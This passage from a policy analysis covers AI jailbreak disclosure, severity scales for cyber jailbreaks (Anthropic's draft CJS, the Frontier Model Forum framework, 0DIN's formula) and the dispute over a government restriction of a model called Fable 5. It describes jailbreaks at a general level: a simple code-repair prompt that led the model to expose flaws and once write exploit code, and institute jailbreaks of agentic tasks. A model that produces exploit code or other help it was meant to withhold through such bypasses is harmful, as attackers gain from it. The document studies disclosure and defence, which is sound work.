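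The programme doesn't pay researchers, however, so someone with a finding about Anthropic's models can get openness for a cyber jailbreak or the chance of a reward for a weapons jailbreak, but not both. Anthropic itself has written that without well-paid, legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks because it faced more pressure over them, not because the risks differ. The timing supports this view, since the programme began just after the government's restriction ended. But safety is also a reason for stricter terms on weapons. Engineers can patch a software flaw that a jailbreak reveals, but nobody can withdraw instructions for making a pathogen once they are public. This justifies keeping prompts and answers secret, but it doesn't justify forbidding a researcher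 to say that a jailbreak existed after it has been fixed.

In July 2026 researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. It sends reports of AI flaws directly to CERT/CC, the centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, so a researcher no longer has to find the right person at each company. The project is at an early stage, and its success depends on developers responding. CERT/CC usually puts pressure on slow companies by publishing the flaw, which is riskier when the flaw is a jailbreak that attackers could copy straight away.

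Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. It would accept reports all year, check submitters' identities and grade severity by a common standard, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and the report would stay secret for a limited period to allow for repairs. Afterwards, the clearinghouse would pay the researcher a reward funded by the developers and help with publication. It would also publish statistics on each model's jailbreaks, their severity and how long they took to fix.

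In June 2026, such a body could have given Anthropic and the government the same written evidence and a severity rating that neither had produced. They might still have disagreed about withdrawing the models, but Anthropic would have had less reason to complain that officials offered only verbal evidence. The makers of the other models that could perform the same tasks would also have heard about the report.

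Developers could decline to join a clearinghouse, or use their funding of it to influence how it graded reports. Its collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for hackers. Existing cooperation between companies suggests that getting every developer to join might be hard. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, already has a mechanism for developers to share information. But SpaceXAI was not among the six member companies that the Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), listed for a congressional subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

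Until a clearinghouse exists, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to rewrite their nondisclosure agreements. Researchers would still have to keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could notify governments and other affected companies. They could also describe their work in general terms once the developer fixes the problem or an agreed waiting period ends.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

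A developer will keep receiving reports of new jailbreaks, so it needs a way to decide which ones matter. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published the proof in June 2026. Software engineers have long accepted that they can't eliminate every flaw, and they rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a score from 0 to 10.

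In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has been developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four measures.

| Measure | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or other models already give the same help | The output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences |
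| Breadth | The technique works on only one vulnerability | The technique works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many attempts | A single prompt works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

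Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's hacking ability, while ease of weaponization measures how little skill with AI models the attacker needs to use it. A jailbreak that needs very careful prompting but produces an attack even an expert hacker couldn't have written would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

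The assessor adds up the four scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. Among its published examples, Anthropic rates a widely shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack as CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). A harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials gets CJS-0.

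If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy to use it is. In all other cases, the calculated level is a minimum. Assessors may raise it if they think the formula underestimates the danger, but may not lower it. The draft gives three reasons for raising a level:

- The jailbreak has produced something severe enough to need a response by itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.
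- The developer has no way to block the jailbreak soon.
- The jailbreak is much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed problems.

The draft doesn't make clear whether assessors may also raise the severity level of a jailbreak that scored zero on capability gain. The calculated level is only a minimum, which suggests they may, but the instruction to stop scoring suggests otherwise. This matters if, for example, two jailbreaks are harmless separately but dangerous together.

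### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program built into a huge number of other programs. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let an attacker take over a server by getting it to log a short piece of text. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model and getting it to find this flaw, either in December 2021 or today.

In the 2021 scenarios, Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model can find the flaw, so it rates the jailbreak as more severe. The capability gain is large because the attacker gets a way into servers around the world. But the total score also depends on the technique. A jailbreak that could reveal only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, and also zero for discoverability if a trusted researcher kept it secret. The formula might then give a catastrophic finding a fairly modest severity level. An assessor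 could raise that level, because the draft lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

In the present-day scenario, the model does the same thing as in 2021, but an attacker no longer gains anything from it because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. Anthropic therefore scores the capability gain at 0, and the result is CJS-0.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

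In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is also limited to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The framework uses similar measures under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. Kumari, in *Explained*, writes that the scores are meant to help organisations identify the most serious jailbreaks and decide which to fix first. The forum is accepting comments until 21 December.

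According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), an assessor scores each measure from 0 to 3, and capability gain limits the effect of the other measures. Anthropic's draft applies such a limit only when the gain is zero. When the gain is above zero, the draft adds the scores, which can give odd results.

Suppose one jailbreak scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the other measures, while another scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the others. Both add up to 7 and get the same initial CJS level, although the first gives attackers little help and the second gives them expert-level help. Under Anthropic's rules, an assessor could raise the level of the more dangerous jailbreak but couldn't lower the level of the nearly useless one. The forum's approach avoids this problem because a low capability gain limits the whole rating.

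### Rating the Fable 5 report

Neither scale existed when Amazon reported its Fable 5 jailbreak, but the published facts are enough for a rough rating. Anthropic has said publicly that it judged the jailbreak minor overall. The scores below are inferences from the two scales' rules, not ratings published by Anthropic or the forum.

| Measure | Published facts | Anthropic's scale (inferred) | Forum's framework (inferred) |
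|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Three other models found the same flaws, and all eight models that tried the exploit demonstration succeeded | 0 | 0 |
| Breadth or scope | The technique worked on several programs, but Anthropic calls it narrow | Not scored | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization or deployment | Researchers asked for ordinary repairs, then turned the results into scripts by hand | Not scored | 2 |
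| Discoverability or ease of discovery | The technique was an ordinary request to repair code | Not scored | 3 |
| Overall | Anthropic: "minor" | CJS-0 | Probably the lowest rating |

The score of 3 for ease of discovery reflects how simple the technique was. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the prompt was "fix this code". Discoverability would be harder to score on Anthropic's scale. A technique this obvious could be treated as public and given the maximum score, but in early June Amazon had shared it only privately, which could justify a zero.

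The three-word prompt could score near either end of the scale, depending almost entirely on capability gain. The score of 0 for gain relies on Anthropic's tests, which used flaws that weaker models could also find. If the prompt also made Fable 5 reveal flaws that no other available model could find, the gain would be 3 or 4. Anthropic's draft states that the company would not want such a technique to reach malicious actors. The breadth would probably be high as well, since people can ask for repairs to almost any program, and the total could approach CJS-4.

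A better test could largely settle this. Testers could take flaws that Mythos 5 had found but other models had missed, ask the original version of Fable 5 to repair the affected code, and count how many of those flaws it exposed. CAISI or the NSA would be well placed to run it. If either already has, it could publish the count without revealing the flaws.

In one case in Amazon's report, Fable 5 wrote exploit code, which is more awkward for Anthropic than the CJS-0 rating suggests. When Anthropic published the draft scale, it also listed what Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block. It classed repairing simple flaws as harmless and finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk. But it classed developing exploits as high-risk, a use the classifiers should block even if other models can do it. By that standard, Fable 5's safeguards failed in this case, although the code gave attackers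 almost nothing new.

Katie Moussouris argues that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour. If she is right, her argument supports a higher severity level, because the draft counts the lack of a good way to block a jailbreak soon as a reason for one. But Anthropic's quick repair suggests that this reason would have carried little weight.

### Developers as graders

Anthropic drafted its severity scale with other developers and rates jailbreaks of its own models. The industry also supports the forum. Developers like to advertise that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Resilient Cyber compares this arrangement to software makers running the system that scores flaws in their own products.

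The rule against lowering a CJS level prevents a manager from overruling the calculated level, but a developer that wants a low rating can still give low scores from the start. Capability gain is the most tempting measure to underrate because a zero there makes the other scores irrelevant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could override the expert only if its leadership approved the decision and included it in published statistics.

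Resilient Cyber would prefer an existing standards group to take over the scale, and suggests OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The project's founding members include people from NIST, the NSA, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's author is also a founding member, and so has a stake in the recommendation. Even so, moving the scale to OWASP would reduce developers' control over it while keeping their expertise.

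Publishing the scales is still an improvement over the secret criteria in the weapons programmes, because an outside expert can check the measures, find a score that looks wrong and say what evidence would change it. Developers have published no comparable scale for jailbreaks that help with biological or chemical weapons, where the consequences could be worse.

### A moving baseline

Both scales measure capability gain against what attackers can already get elsewhere, so a jailbreak's rating can fall without anyone fixing it. If a new open model can find the same flaws, a CJS-3 jailbreak might become CJS-1. The lower rating makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because fixing that jailbreak would no longer deprive attackers of much. But lower ratings can also make the situation look better while attackers become more capable.

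Other developers' weak safeguards make the problem worse. If Grok can easily be jailbroken into giving the same help, Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds nothing to what attackers can already do, and SpaceXAI could make the same argument about Grok. Both would be right, and neither would have to act. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with the tools and information attackers already have, but it doesn't specify whether those include what attackers could get by jailbreaking another company's model. It should probably exclude that, at least when the other developer could reasonably be expected to block the jailbreak.

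0DIN, a bug bounty programme independent of the model developers, scores jailbreaks in nearly the opposite way. Its formula, set out in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, combines four numbers between 0 and 1: the share of vendors affected (V), the share of models affected (M), how well the technique transfers to other subjects (T) and the quality of the answers (Q).

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3T + 0.3Q)

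In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models scores 6.95. If it affected all five vendors, with the other numbers unchanged, it would score 7.95. A weakness shared by the whole industry therefore scores higher on 0DIN's scale, whereas on Anthropic's scale being shared can reduce the capability gain.

0DIN's score helps show which techniques several companies should fix together, while capability gain is more useful to a government considering whether to restrict one model. Restricting Fable 5 achieves little if attackers can switch to Kimi K2.7. But a government that used only capability gain would have no reason to act against any single developer when every developer's models had the same dangerous weakness.

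### Low ratings, deadlines and government action

A developer could use a low rating as an excuse to do nothing. Ferreira reports that the forum's framework does not treat a zero as a reason to ignore a jailbreak. Anthropic's term "informational" is less clear on this point. The company did block Amazon's technique, which would probably be CJS-0 on its own scale, but only while it was under a government ban.

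A rating can also be too low because it leaves out how people use the model. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can operate a company's computer systems by itself. The same technique could produce an embarrassing answer from the chatbot and cause serious damage through the other model. Neither scale separately measures what the jailbroken model is connected to.

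Experience with software flaws suggests that severity ratings alone should not determine repair deadlines. US federal agencies used to set deadlines mainly by CVSS score, but the scores alone were a poor guide to which flaws attackers would exploit. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced this approach with one that gives more weight to circumstances, such as whether attackers are already using a flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

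Anthropic's draft does not tie any level to a repair deadline, a withdrawal or government action, and the published accounts of the forum's framework describe no such link. Anthropic presents its scale as a common language for developers and governments. If both sides had agreed on 12 June that Amazon's jailbreak was CJS-2, they would still have had no rule for how quickly Anthropic had to fix it or whether Fable 5 could stay online in the meantime.

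Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that their clearinghouse could provide a basis for mandatory repair deadlines. These could depend on the jailbreak's severity rating and on whether anyone had used it to cause harm, which Anthropic could often check in its stored Fable 5 traffic. A regulator could then allow several weeks to fix a serious jailbreak that nobody appeared to have used, but demand an immediate temporary block if the records showed an attack in progress.

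## Arguments for and against restricting a model over a refused fix

A developer and a government could agree on how severe a jailbreak is and still disagree about whether the government may restrict the model when the developer declines to act. Both sides of the Fable 5 dispute made arguments about this that apply to any developer. They also agreed on more than their conclusions suggest, because officials defended the order by appealing to standards that critics accused them of ignoring.

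### Arguments for restriction

David Sacks argued that Anthropic had to repair Fable 5's safeguards or withdraw the model. In his view, Anthropic could justify the release only because those safeguards separated Fable 5 from the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and Amazon had found a way past them. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues more cautiously that if people can easily jailbreak Fable 5, it may pose a foreseeable risk large enough that a government would step in if any other technology posed it.

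The second premise is the weak point. One way past a safeguard doesn't make the safeguard useless, and Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks would remain. Sacks's argument also requires that Amazon's technique reached the abilities that make Mythos 5 dangerous. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers a defence of Sacks's view that compares the model to a bear that has only eaten two flowers so far but is still out of its cage. Mowshowitz would accept this reasoning in many other AI safety cases, but he thinks this bear never got out, because Fable 5 had only repaired code when asked. A test on harder flaws could settle the matter, but nobody has published one.

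Sacks relied on Amazon's report, but there was better evidence for his premise. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, notes that the British AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended the method to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic itself disclosed this in the model's documentation.

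Critics also used Anthropic's own warnings against it. The company had called its Mythos technology too dangerous for general release, and Sacks wrote that it had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that two days before the order, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous AI releases. On this argument, a company that holds such views can't complain when the government acts on them. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the order on Amodei's "fear mongering", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

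Anthropic's warnings are good evidence that the underlying model is dangerous, but not that Amazon's technique unlocked its dangerous capabilities. Amodei had also attached conditions to the power he proposed. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting third-party risk assessment and protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic can therefore support a power to block models and still object to how officials used it. LeCun's remark doesn't help the administration, because if Anthropic's warnings were baseless, the order had no threat to address.

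Officials also argued that they could not wait. Cai and Haslett (2026) write in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that officials felt they had "proof" after checking with the National Security Agency. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. The full argument is that a serious jailbreak may do irreversible harm before anyone fully understands it, whereas officials can lift a mistaken restriction, so they should restrict first when in doubt.

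Whether withdrawing the model is justified depends on what withdrawal would cost and how much it would reduce the risk of an attack. Suppose that switching a model off for a week costs its users $200 million, and that an attack using the jailbreak would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented). Withdrawal is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such an attack by more than 2 percentage points. But if attackers can get the same help from another model, withdrawal barely lowers that chance, however terrible the attack would be. Officials can act without certainty, but they need some reason to think that withdrawal would make an attack less likely.

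Withdrawal is also harder to reverse than supporters of this argument assume. An article in Lawfare describes a worldwide loss of trust that outlasted the order. The Japanese AI company Sakana advertised its new model as free from the risk of export controls, and the American defence contractor Palantir urged customers to use models with downloadable weights so that nobody could cut them off. This harm grows as a restriction continues. Uncertainty can therefore justify a short pause while officials test a jailbreak, but it is a poor reason for an order with no end date.

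A pause also has to achieve something. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier assumed that rivals were at most a few months behind Anthropic, so a ban could only delay the problem. He thought the delay might be useful if governments used it to agree on a common response, but he saw no institution that could organise one.

The last argument for restriction is that without some penalty, developers will leave too many jailbreaks open, because fixes annoy paying customers and the victims of an unfixed jailbreak are often people who aren't customers. Sacks came close to this argument when he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, and xAI's failure to answer the October 2025 report is consistent with it. Mowshowitz opposed the order but saw a possible benefit in the government having shown that it would act on a perceived AI danger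 even at great economic cost.

But a penalty improves behaviour only if companies can tell what will trigger it. Lutnick mentioned neither a jailbreak nor a refusal in his letter. The order also restricted a developer with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, while others with much weaker ones faced no restriction. Developers could conclude that they should talk less about their models' dangers or discourage business partners from testing the models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that security experts also feared companies would remove abilities that defenders rely on.

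### Arguments against restriction

Anthropic's main argument was that a restriction protects people only if it denies attackers a capability they can't easily get elsewhere. Other public models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do, so Anthropic argued that restricting it protected nobody. *Fable 5 is back* (2026), by the cybersecurity company Immersive Labs, adds that taking one hosted model offline pushes users towards downloadable models, which no government can switch off. Schneier points out that attackers may not need a leading model. A company in Prague used a smaller, cheaper model with better supporting software to reproduce the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify.

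Officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, according to Fortune (2026). They have a point, since Anthropic compared the models only on fairly easy flaws. Much then depends on who bears the burden of proof. For the first few days, it seems fair to ask the developer to show that a jailbreak is harmless, because the developer knows its model best. To keep a restriction longer, the government should have to show that the jailbreak is dangerous.

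Anthropic also argued that every leading model has narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that one is enough to justify withdrawal would, if applied consistently, stop nearly all new releases. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a research centre on emerging technology at Georgetown University, told the Financial Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that it is widely agreed that developers can't fully fix jailbreaks. *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), by AI Village, a group that organises public events for attacking AI models, accepts that governments have a right to regulate AI but argues that they could not consistently require perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

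This argument defeats any demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak, which officials reportedly made in the days after the order. It does not defeat the rule that Sacks defended, under which a government acts when a jailbreak is serious and the developer refuses to fix it. A developer could obey that rule by blocking each serious technique as people report it. The rule does need a way to separate serious jailbreaks from minor ones, and CNAS proposes four measures:

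- how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on
- whether it works only in single exchanges or also in long conversations and autonomous tasks
- how dangerous the unlocked abilities are, compared with what is already available
- how many people can obtain or reproduce it

The measure concerning autonomous tasks is a useful addition to the industry's two scales, neither of which scores it separately.

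Other critics objected that the government had not restricted comparable models from Anthropic's rivals, such as GPT-5.5. They argued that if a model's abilities justify a restriction, officials should restrict every model with similar abilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, took the omission as a sign that the national security case was weak. CyberScoop notes that the government did not restrict Daybreak either, an OpenAI product that also finds and repairs software flaws.

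The administration could reply that it has to restrict one model first, and that Fable 5's safeguards were blocking more dangerous abilities than GPT-5.5 had. Two weeks later it also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so Anthropic was not the only company affected. But the difference in abilities is disputable, since Schneier cites a British group that found OpenAI's latest public model as powerful as Mythos. OpenAI was also only asked to limit its release, not required to.

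### The security professionals' open letter

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter against the order. The signatories sent it to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on 14 June, SC Media reports. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, including people at Adobe, Zoom and the security company Sophos.

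The letter's central argument is that a ban helps attackers more than it hurts them. Attackers and defenders are both trying to find the same flaws first, and a ban takes the model away from defenders, who obey the law, while attackers can switch to other tools. AI Village, which helped write the letter, added that attackers now exploit newly reported flaws faster than they used to, and that many volunteers who maintain widely used software, many of them not American, rely on AI to keep up.

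Katie Moussouris had seen an export control backfire in this way before. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and dual-use exports, added controls on "intrusion software". As she explains in Luta Security's post, the wording was so broad that it also covered work such as reporting flaws and responding to attacks. She and other experts then spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

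The signatories argued that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding flaws, but also that the government had taken the best models away from defenders. The first argument weakens the second, because if other models are nearly as good, defenders lost little by switching. According to Defense One (2026), the signatories even wrote that Fable 5's safeguards were so strict that security professionals joked about them on launch day.

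Both claims can be true, because Amazon's tests involved simple flaws and a stronger model helps most with subtle ones. But the argument about defenders then applies mainly to Mythos 5. Vetted organisations used that model for security work without Fable 5's strict safeguards, and they lost access to it because of a jailbreak they did not need. This makes the restriction on Mythos 5 harder to defend than the one on Fable 5.

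The signatories did not reject regulation. Defense One reports that they recommended making AI policy through a democratic process with advice from industry and academia. They also wanted transparent enforcement that gave companies "appropriate time" to fix problems.

### The charge of retaliation

Several critics suspected that officials were punishing Anthropic. The company was still fighting the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in court when the order arrived. President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models in February 2026, according to the R Street Institute. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that the administration had been openly hostile to the company, which raised serious questions about the administration's motives.

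Some officials' remarks strengthened the suspicion. One told Axios that Anthropic had "screwed us" after colleagues had argued for giving it a chance. Axios also reported that the administration resented the company for turning to Moussouris, whom it regarded as a "radical Democrat". A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be a change of attitude, though it is hard to see how that would reduce the danger from a jailbreak.

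Sacks wrote that anyone who connected the order with Anthropic's earlier disputes was wrong and that the administration valued the company's technology. A White House official also told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated. Some evidence supports them. The White House had led efforts to repair relations with Anthropic after that dispute, and the Commerce Department restored both models within 18 days. The administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute.

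Resentment probably affected how officials interpreted Anthropic's response, but the evidence does not show that they invented the threat. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, suggested that people in Sacks's camp could interpret a clarification from Amodei as a refusal. That would be more likely if they already distrusted him.

Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the order's true cause is largely beside the point. He thinks the lack of a legal framework matters more, because it leaves the government to improvise with laws written for other purposes. But the two are connected. If officials had published criteria in advance, they could have answered the charge of retaliation by showing that Fable 5 met them. They kept the criteria and most of the evidence secret, so outsiders could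 judge the order only by how much they trusted each side.

### Positions between the two sides

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 offline when officials asked, but that the order was still wrong. These views are compatible because it can be wise to grant a request that the government should not enforce. He thought a company should try to talk officials out of a mistaken request. If they insist, it should withdraw the model while discussions continue, until it becomes clear that officials won't change their minds any time soon. He wanted companies to be in the habit of complying first because some future request may concern a real emergency, and he warned that a company will one day insist that a dangerous model is fine.

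If a company withdraws a product used by hundreds of millions of people after one unexplained phone call, officials may learn that they don't need to give reasons, and the next call may come with even less evidence. A time limit would reduce this problem. For example, a developer could promise to suspend a model for three days at the government's request, on condition that officials share their evidence within that time.

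Other critics objected to the use of export controls. The R Street Institute argued that such controls work only where officials can inspect physical goods, and that a cloud service offers nothing to inspect. This goes too far, since export law has long covered information as well as goods. The institute added that foreign users can disguise their location, and that the order did not stop Americans from passing on Fable 5's answers. This practical objection is sound, because Anthropic could comply only by cutting off every user. The institute also warned that later administrations could use export controls against any company they found inconvenient.

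Toner called export control very poorly suited to the government's aim, because it also kept the model from allies who needed it for cyber defence. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British users but did not get one, according to reports that Mowshowitz quoted.

The economist Tyler Cowen argued more broadly in The Free Press that declaring a model too dangerous for unrestricted use could cripple AI progress in the United States and elsewhere. He disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board. His worry is a reason to avoid careless or frequent restrictions, but a rare restriction with clear criteria would do much less damage to progress.

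### Conditions implied by both sides

Together, these arguments imply seven conditions for restricting a model over a refused fix. Officials' defence of the order supports most of them.

- **Serious capability gain:** Sacks said the jailbreak let people operate a cyberweapon, and Anthropic said it gave attackers nothing new. Both assumed that the gain matters.
- **Available fix:** Officials blamed Anthropic for not making a repair, which is fair only if it could have made one.
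- **Shared evidence:** Officials expected Amodei to recognise a serious threat, so they had to show him why it was serious.
- **Time to respond:** The open letter's signatories asked for time to make repairs. Officials said they had begged Anthropic for hours, which suggests they also thought a developer should get a chance to act.
- **Proportionate measure:** Officials called the order a last resort, so by their own account milder measures should come first.
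- **Equal treatment:** By denying retaliation, Sacks accepted that a quarrel with a company is no reason to restrict its product.
- **Review:** Officials can reverse a mistake only if someone checks for one. Amodei and Warner both wanted safeguards against arbitrary decisions.

In an emergency, officials may have to restrict a model before they have shared all their evidence or heard the developer's full reply. They can share the rest and hear the developer out soon afterwards, as EU law requires in urgent cases. But if the jailbreak doesn't help people do anything harmful that they couldn't already do, no procedure can justify the restriction, because it would protect nobody.

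If no fix exists, the developer doesn't deserve blame for refusing to make one, but the model may be just as dangerous. The government then has to justify a restriction by the danger alone, and it should need stronger evidence of that danger because the developer can't end the restriction by fixing the model.

The table applies the conditions to three cases. For Grok, the first condition concerns the harm from the images themselves, because users needed no new expertise to make them.

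| Condition | Fable 5, June 2026 | Grok, January 2026 | Report to xAI, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious gain or harm | Not shown; other models did the same tasks, but nobody has published tests on harder flaws | Yes; users made sexual images of real people, some apparently children | Probably, but only the researcher has described the evidence |
| Available fix | Yes within weeks, but not within 90 minutes | Yes, though X's first fixes were incomplete | Probably; other developers had much stronger safeguards |
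| Shared evidence | Partly; Anthropic had Amazon's findings but not the government's reasoning | Yes; the images were public | Yes, to the company; no regulator is known to have received it |
| Time to respond | No; 90 minutes, and the order came about three hours later | Eight days in Malaysia, less in Indonesia | Ample, but nobody set a deadline |
| Proportionate measure | No; all users lost both models, including vetted users of Mythos 5 | Partly; both countries blocked all of Grok because of one function | No official measure |
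| Equal treatment | Doubtful; GPT-5.5 stayed available | Unclear; other "undressing" apps existed | No official measure |
| Review | Weak; no hearing, and the only known lawsuit ended before a ruling | Partly; both governments restored access after X promised or added safeguards | No official measure |

Malaysia's block on Grok comes closest to meeting the conditions. The order against Fable 5 fails on time and proportionality, and the government has not publicly shown that it meets the first condition. If the NSA showed that Amazon's technique exposed flaws that only Mythos 5 could otherwise find, a short suspension of Fable 5 would be much easier to defend, but the 90-minute deadline and the ban on Mythos 5 would still need separate reasons.

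The report to xAI described what may have been the most dangerous output of the three, yet no government is known to have acted on it. Under the conditions, a government could not have restricted the model immediately, because the company was silent and might have fixed the jailbreak without announcing it. The government could have sent a formal notice with the evidence attached and a short deadline for a reply. If the company had ignored that notice and the jailbreak still worked, the case for restriction would have been stronger than it was for Fable 5.

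### Lesser measures

A government that wants a developer to act can often use a milder measure than a ban. CNAS lists several steps that affect the model directly, including blocking the reported jailbreak, improving the safeguards generally, limiting access to users with verified identities and, last, cutting off public access. Identity verification would have suited Fable 5 better than a nationality rule, because defenders could have kept access to the model while anonymous users lost it. Verification would still have taken time to set up, and some harmless users would have been unable or unwilling to prove who they were.

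Public warnings are quick and need little legal authority, but Amazon's technique was so simple that almost any useful description would have revealed it to attackers. A warning works better when the complaint is about the developer's conduct, because a regulator could announce, without describing the method, that a developer had failed to answer a report about chemical weapons. That might have put real pressure on xAI, but less on Anthropic, which had already made its disagreement public.

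Fines leave the model available to legitimate users, and a regulator can increase them for each day a serious jailbreak stays open. But a regulator can fine a developer only for breaking a law, and the fine has to be large enough to influence the developer's decision. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is about a millionth of the $900 billion at which the Financial Times valued Anthropic in June. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover is far more likely to change a large developer's decision. Fines also work too slowly when attackers are already using a jailbreak.

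A procurement ban is easier to justify than a general restriction, because a government may choose its own suppliers without proving that a product endangers the public. But a ban doesn't stop criminals from using the model. It also would have added little pressure on Anthropic, since the president had already told federal agencies to stop using its models over an unrelated dispute, though some continued. A standing procurement rule would be more useful. For example, agencies could buy AI models only from developers that accept jailbreak reports and answer them within a fixed time, which would give companies a reason to respond before any dispute begins.

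Liability lets victims sue a developer that carelessly left a jailbreak open, so officials don't have to predict which jailbreaks will cause harm. But victims may never learn which model an attacker used. Even if they do, the developer can argue that the attacker would have got the same help elsewhere, so a weakness shared by every model might leave nobody liable. Compensation also comes too late for the worst harms, such as a biological attack.

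Officials can also protect the likely targets. CNAS suggests that when a jailbreak makes cyberattacks easier, the government should help threatened organisations strengthen their systems. This takes longer than sending an order to one company, but it protects these organisations against attackers who use a different model.
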